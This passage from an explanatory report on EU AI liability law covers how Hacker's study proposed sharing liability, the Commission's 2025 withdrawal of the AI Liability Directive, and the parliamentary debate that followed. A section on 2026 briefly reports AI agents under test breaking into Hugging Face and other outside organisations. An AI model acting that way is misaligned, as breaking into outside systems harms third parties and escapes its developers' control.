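How much weight the argument deserves depends on how often a tool trained on balanced data would have made the same mistakes. Suppose the skewed tool wrongly rejects 20 out of every 100 qualified women, and the balanced tool would have rejected only 5 of those 20. The skewed data then caused 15 of the 20 rejections, so there is a 75% chance that it caused any one of them. If the balanced tool would have rejected 18 of the 20, the chance falls to 10%, and the vendor has a serious defence. The word "automatically" therefore matters, because a general remark about fallibility should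 not be enough, but evidence about this tool should count. The best evidence would come from running the bookkeeper's application through a corrected version.

### Sharing the bill

Several companies may have harmed the bookkeeper, and the study proposed joint liability along the supply chain. Suppose a court awards her EUR 30,000 against the freight company, the tool's vendor and the maker of the underlying model. Under joint liability, she could normally collect the whole sum from any one of them, most likely the freight company, which would then seek contributions from the other two. The rules for seeking these contributions, known as recourse, vary between countries. Inside Privacy lists three options that Hacker put forward for sharing the burden fairly.

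The court would presume that the liable companies owe equal shares, here EUR 10,000 each. The freight company would not have to prove how much the vendor contributed to the harm, which would require the same technical evidence that the bookkeeper struggled to get. But the split depends on how many companies are liable, not on what each did. An employer that neglected its checks would owe half if only it and the vendor were liable, but a third if a reseller were liable too. The presumption is therefore reasonable only if any of the companies can rebut it with evidence.

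Exempting small and medium-sized companies would protect start-ups from ruinous claims, but someone else would have to bear the loss. If the vendor were exempt from the bookkeeper's claim and the other companies could not pay, she would get no compensation. If the exemption applied only to recourse, the freight company would bear the loss caused by the vendor's skewed data. Subsidised insurance, which Hacker had recommended in the earlier paper, would protect small companies while avoiding both results.

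The third option was to ban contract terms that waive or restrict a downstream company's right of recourse. Without a ban, a large model provider can put such a waiver in its standard terms, and a small customer must accept it or go without the model. The ban may raise prices because suppliers would charge for the risk, but suppliers are usually better placed to reduce it. Linklaters reports that Hacker also wanted the Commission to draft model contract terms for allocating liability. Companies could still agree on how to divide responsibilities. The earlier paper encouraged this for foundation models, where the provider and the company using the model would both be liable to the victim but could divide the AI Act's duties and seek reimbursement accordingly.

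Under Bertolini's preferred approach, a single operator would be liable, so a claimant such as the bookkeeper would not have to work out whom to sue. The operator would still seek to recover the compensation from its suppliers, so lawmakers would face the same questions about how to divide liability and how to treat waivers.

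## From publication to withdrawal, and the debate since (September 2024 to December 2026)

National governments had shown little interest in the AI Liability Directive before Hacker's study came out, and the study did not visibly change that. According to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, diplomats had been indifferent to the directive since the Commission presented it.

### Resistance in the Council

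The Council published the member states' comments in October 2024. On 25 October Hungary, which was chairing the Council, answered the critics with a discussion paper. MediaLaws, relying on the news service MLex, reports that the paper contained significant amendments and would have made the directive's rebuttable presumption easier to invoke. That change would have brought the text slightly closer to what Hacker wanted. But on 11 November, in the Council's working group on civil law, France, Italy, Denmark and other countries repeated their objections. One was that the text was too complex for victims to use, and there was also a call to withdraw it completely.

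To block a law like this one, at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population have to oppose it. France, Italy and Denmark together have about 30%, so they needed allies. They probably had some, since Freeman, a lawyer at Covington, describes strong opposition from a coalition of countries. But the Council never voted, so we do not know whether the opponents could have blocked the directive.

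### A divided Parliament

Parliament was also divided. When the Legal Affairs Committee discussed the directive on 5 December, members disagreed about whether the EU should harmonise AI liability at all, according to Parliament's tracking page.

The Internal Market Committee, which had to give an opinion, was more hostile. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* describes its debate on 28 January 2025. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who was drafting the opinion, rejected the text and wanted to see the effects of the revised Product Liability Directive first. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said many stakeholders she had met wanted the Commission to withdraw the directive because they knew of no case that existing law would fail to cover. The Social Democrats and the radical left supported it.

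The Commission had not found such a case in 2022 either, which supports Hahn's point. But the lack of known cases is a weak argument against a law meant to give claimants access to evidence, because a job applicant who cannot find out how a tool scored her will usually not sue, and her case will not become known.

Voss, the rapporteur, replied that Europe had 27 different liability laws and could perhaps combine them. He also said he would consider dropping the directive if it brought no added value. A week earlier he had set out a timetable, with a draft report on 4 June 2025, a committee vote in January 2026 and a plenary vote in February 2026.

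The Legal Affairs Committee held a hearing on 30 January that included a presentation of Hacker's study. Kroet (2025), in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*, reports that the study pointed to problems with large language models, such as ChatGPT, falling outside product liability law. The revised directive treats software as a product, but it does not cover certain kinds of harm. For example, a chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone may violate that person's rights without causing any injury that product liability covers.

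Voss opened a six-week consultation on 3 February. Eight days later, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal.

### The withdrawal

The Commission made the announcement in an annex to its 2025 work programme, adopted on 11 February. It gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The Commission also said it would assess whether to put forward another proposal or choose another type of approach.

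Kroet reports that the Commission indicated the proposal could avoid withdrawal if Parliament and the Council committed to extensive work on it over the coming year. Euronews' *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules* reports that the Council had no plans even to discuss the withdrawal at working level. In Parliament, the left and the Greens mostly wanted to continue work on the directive, while the centre-right and the conservatives mostly wanted to stop.

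The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, was split. Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". His party colleague Andreas Schwab preferred to focus on the AI Act and revisit liability in two years.

On 18 February, the political groups' coordinators on the Internal Market Committee voted to keep working on the file. On 20 May, however, the committee voted 32 to 15 to adopt an opinion rejecting the directive, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*.

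Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped negotiate the AI Act, also wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and two commissioners. They asked the Commission to include an updated version of the directive in its next package of digital simplification measures (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*). The Commission instead approved the withdrawal on 16 July, and the Official Journal published the notice, C/2025/5423, on 6 October 2025, according to the Council of the EU (2025).

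Parliament's last option was to challenge the withdrawal in court. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) had predicted that the EU's Court of Justice would probably uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately. On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly not to sue. However, the vote overstates how many members agreed with the Commission. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, reports that progressive members gave up the challenge partly to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit.

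### Why the Commission gave up

"No foreseeable agreement" fairly described the mood in the Council, but it was a forecast about negotiations that had hardly begun. Parliament had not adopted a position, and the directive had been on hold pending the AI Act for most of the time since it was proposed.

Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that the Commission had looked for proposals that were stuck, "at times for many years". That description fits the ePrivacy Regulation, which the Commission had proposed in 2017 and dropped in the same work programme, better than the AI Liability Directive, for which it had circulated an updated text less than seven months earlier. LexisNexis, which quotes Šefčovič, also reports that the directive was added to the list at the last minute after pressure from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, which would suggest that the Commission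 was doing more than clearing out stalled proposals.

The Commission was trying to simplify EU law at the time, and at the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, von der Leyen had promised to "cut red tape". Voss blamed lobbying by large technology companies. Technology companies had argued that the revised Product Liability Directive was enough, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the decision. This shows that the industry wanted the result, but it does not show that lobbying decided the matter.

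Some observers linked the withdrawal to US Vice President JD Vance, who attacked European technology regulation at the same summit. He spoke on 11 February, the day the Commission adopted the work programme, so the speech itself probably came too late to matter much. Mondaq's *EU Commission Withdraws AI Liability Directive* notes that he named the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, two laws already in force. American pressure in the preceding weeks may have had some effect, and Benifei complained of pressure from "global allies". Verfassungsblog accepts that the US may have influenced the decision but adds that the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit.

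Most likely, the governments' resistance made the directive easy to drop, and the simplification drive determined when the Commission dropped it.

### Did the study contribute?

There is no evidence that Hacker's study caused the withdrawal. He had argued for a broader law, and doubts about the directive predated his study. Linklaters' *EU AI Liability Directive on hold*, written nearly two years after the original proposal, already described both Parliament and the Council as sceptical.

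The study could still have hurt the directive by being too ambitious. Governments that disliked a light directive would presumably have disliked a regulation on all software even more, and they may have feared that Parliament would ask for one. But the objections reported from the Council in November concerned the Commission's text. Hacker's recommendations could first have become amendments in Voss's draft report, which was four months away when the Commission gave up on the directive.

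Hacker had also criticised the Commission's impact assessment, and opponents of the directive could have cited his criticism. *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* (Werner, 2025) reports that the Internal Market Committee considered the proposal unsupported by evidence. This overlaps with Hacker's criticism, but he wanted the EU to assess stronger options, while the committee thought a new law premature and unnecessary.

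The closest match is Virkkunen's argument, reported in IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states. Hacker had made the same point in his case for a regulation. She may have taken it from him, but she could have reached it independently, because it applies to any directive that leaves fault and damage to national law. Fragmentation is also a poor reason to withdraw the proposal without replacing it, since the 27 sets of national rules remain in force.

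The study had no obvious effect even on Voss, who had the most use for it. In July 2024, before it appeared, he was worried about overlaps with product liability but already thought there were enough "loopholes" to justify going ahead. His January 2025 argument about 27 liability laws repeated one the Commission had made in 2022. The study may have strengthened his case, but he would probably have continued without it.

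### A second study with a different answer

Parliament published Bertolini's study on 24 July 2025, eight days after the Commission had approved the withdrawal. Bertolini compared four options: withdrawing the directive, keeping it unchanged, adding a specific fault-based rule for high-risk AI, and making liability for high-risk AI strict. He preferred strict liability. He ranked keeping the directive unchanged below withdrawing it because he thought both would leave Europe with fragmented rules, but the unchanged directive would also make it harder to pass a better law later.

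This was a better argument for withdrawal than the Commission's, although Bertolini rejected withdrawal too. He reasoned that courts would find the presumptions complicated and of little help to claimants, and would soon turn to more familiar national rules, especially on strict liability. Hacker also thought the directive too weak, but he treated its presumptions and disclosure rules as something to build on.

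Bertolini considered these tools largely redundant once liability was strict. According to Inside Privacy, his proposal would require only limited cooperation between the parties in exchanging evidence. A company could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful, only by invoking force majeure and perhaps reckless behaviour by the victim. Damages would be uncapped and would include damage to the AI system itself, which product liability law excludes. Hacker's earlier paper had combined strict liability with a cap.

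Bertolini's rule is simpler for a collision with a high-risk robot, because the victim claims from one operator and does not have to investigate who made which mistake. The rule works less well for the bookkeeper whom the hiring tool rejected, because all the other rejected applicants could claim too, unless the law excluded deserved rejections from its definition of harm. The court would then have to decide whether she deserved her rejection, and she would need the tool's data to argue her case. Disclosure is therefore still needed for systems designed to select people.

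The effect of having no EU rules depends partly on what individual countries do next. Bertolini expected national laws to multiply, noting that Germany already had legislation on automated driving and Italy was considering a bill on AI. Peter Craddock, a partner at the law firm Keller and Heckman, told IAPP that differences between national regimes do not usually lead to massive differences in outcome. Both could be right, because Craddock was describing the law as it stood in early 2025 and Bertolini was worried about special rules still to come.

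### The incidents of 2026

The debate revived after several incidents involving AI agents in the summer of 2026, including one in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents had reached outside organisations during testing. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then floated his own liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

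Suppose AI agents being tested break into a European software company, which then spends EUR 200,000 repairing its systems. Companies cannot claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, and it is also unclear whether a model still in testing counts as a product on the market. The company would have to prove carelessness under national law, which would require the agents' logs and the developer's safety tests.

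The 2022 proposal would have given it a right to these records only if the agents counted as a high-risk system. It could have asked for them under Hacker's proposal, which also let courts order disclosure for general-purpose AI. The incidents are probably the best real-world support so far for his wider category. They support his presumption of causation less, since logs may well show which agent did what. It would be harder to establish which precautions the developer should have taken.

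### The debate of 22 October 2026

Members of Parliament called for the directive's revival in written question E-10-2026-003743. The Commission defended the withdrawal in a plenary debate on global AI governance on 22 October (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward". He added that Parliament and the Council had not agreed and were unlikely to do so soon, and that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability.

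Síkela was right about the Council, but his account leaves out the Commission's role. If LexisNexis is right about Virkkunen's pressure, at least one senior commissioner wanted the directive withdrawn. It is also a little misleading to say that Parliament and the Council had not agreed, because they had not yet started negotiating with each other.

Supporters of new rules wanted different laws. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, and wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Voss proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, together with mandatory testing and liability requirements. Reviving the 2022 text would satisfy Agius Saliba but do little about the testing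 incidents. None of these proposals includes Hacker's central idea, a regulation for all software, although in 2025 Verfassungsblog had discussed both a regulation and a wider scope as possible next steps.

On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind American and Chinese competitors. She thought the AI Act was already a full rulebook. At a summit in Dublin the week before, Virkkunen had similarly said that the Act was enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

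The AI Act may reduce the number of accidents. But its fines do not compensate the victims of those that still happen, as Benifei pointed out in an interview that Soares cites. Parts of the Act are also not yet in force, and the package of amendments that Kokalari helped to steer through Parliament delayed a core part of it.

Her concern about competitiveness is harder to judge. The extra liability premiums the Commission estimated in 2022 were tiny for an industry of this size, but the estimate predates agents that can break into other companies' systems, and insurers might now charge much more.

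### What applies from 9 December 2026

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so anyone who wants to see how courts apply the new rules before adding another law may have to wait years.

Some of the cases now in the news would fall under the new rules. On 10 November Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, held a seminar on children and chatbots, described in its *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026). The main speaker was Megan Garcia, an American whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 and who believes that chatbots on Character.AI contributed to his death. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, said that parents may see what a chatbot told their child but can hardly find out how the company designed it to respond to a distressed child.

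European parents in this situation could bring a product liability claim and ask the court to order disclosure. They would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and contributed to the death, though presumptions would help them in some cases. A child who became emotionally dependent on a chatbot but had no recognised medical condition would have no such claim. Renew Europe recalled the Commission's promise to assess whether a new directive was warranted, and said the assessment should consider how easily families can get redress. It did not call for a new directive itself.

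The new rules still do not cover lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. Reviving the AI Liability Directive might not help these customers either, because it covered only non-contractual claims and a bank's customers have usually signed a contract with it.
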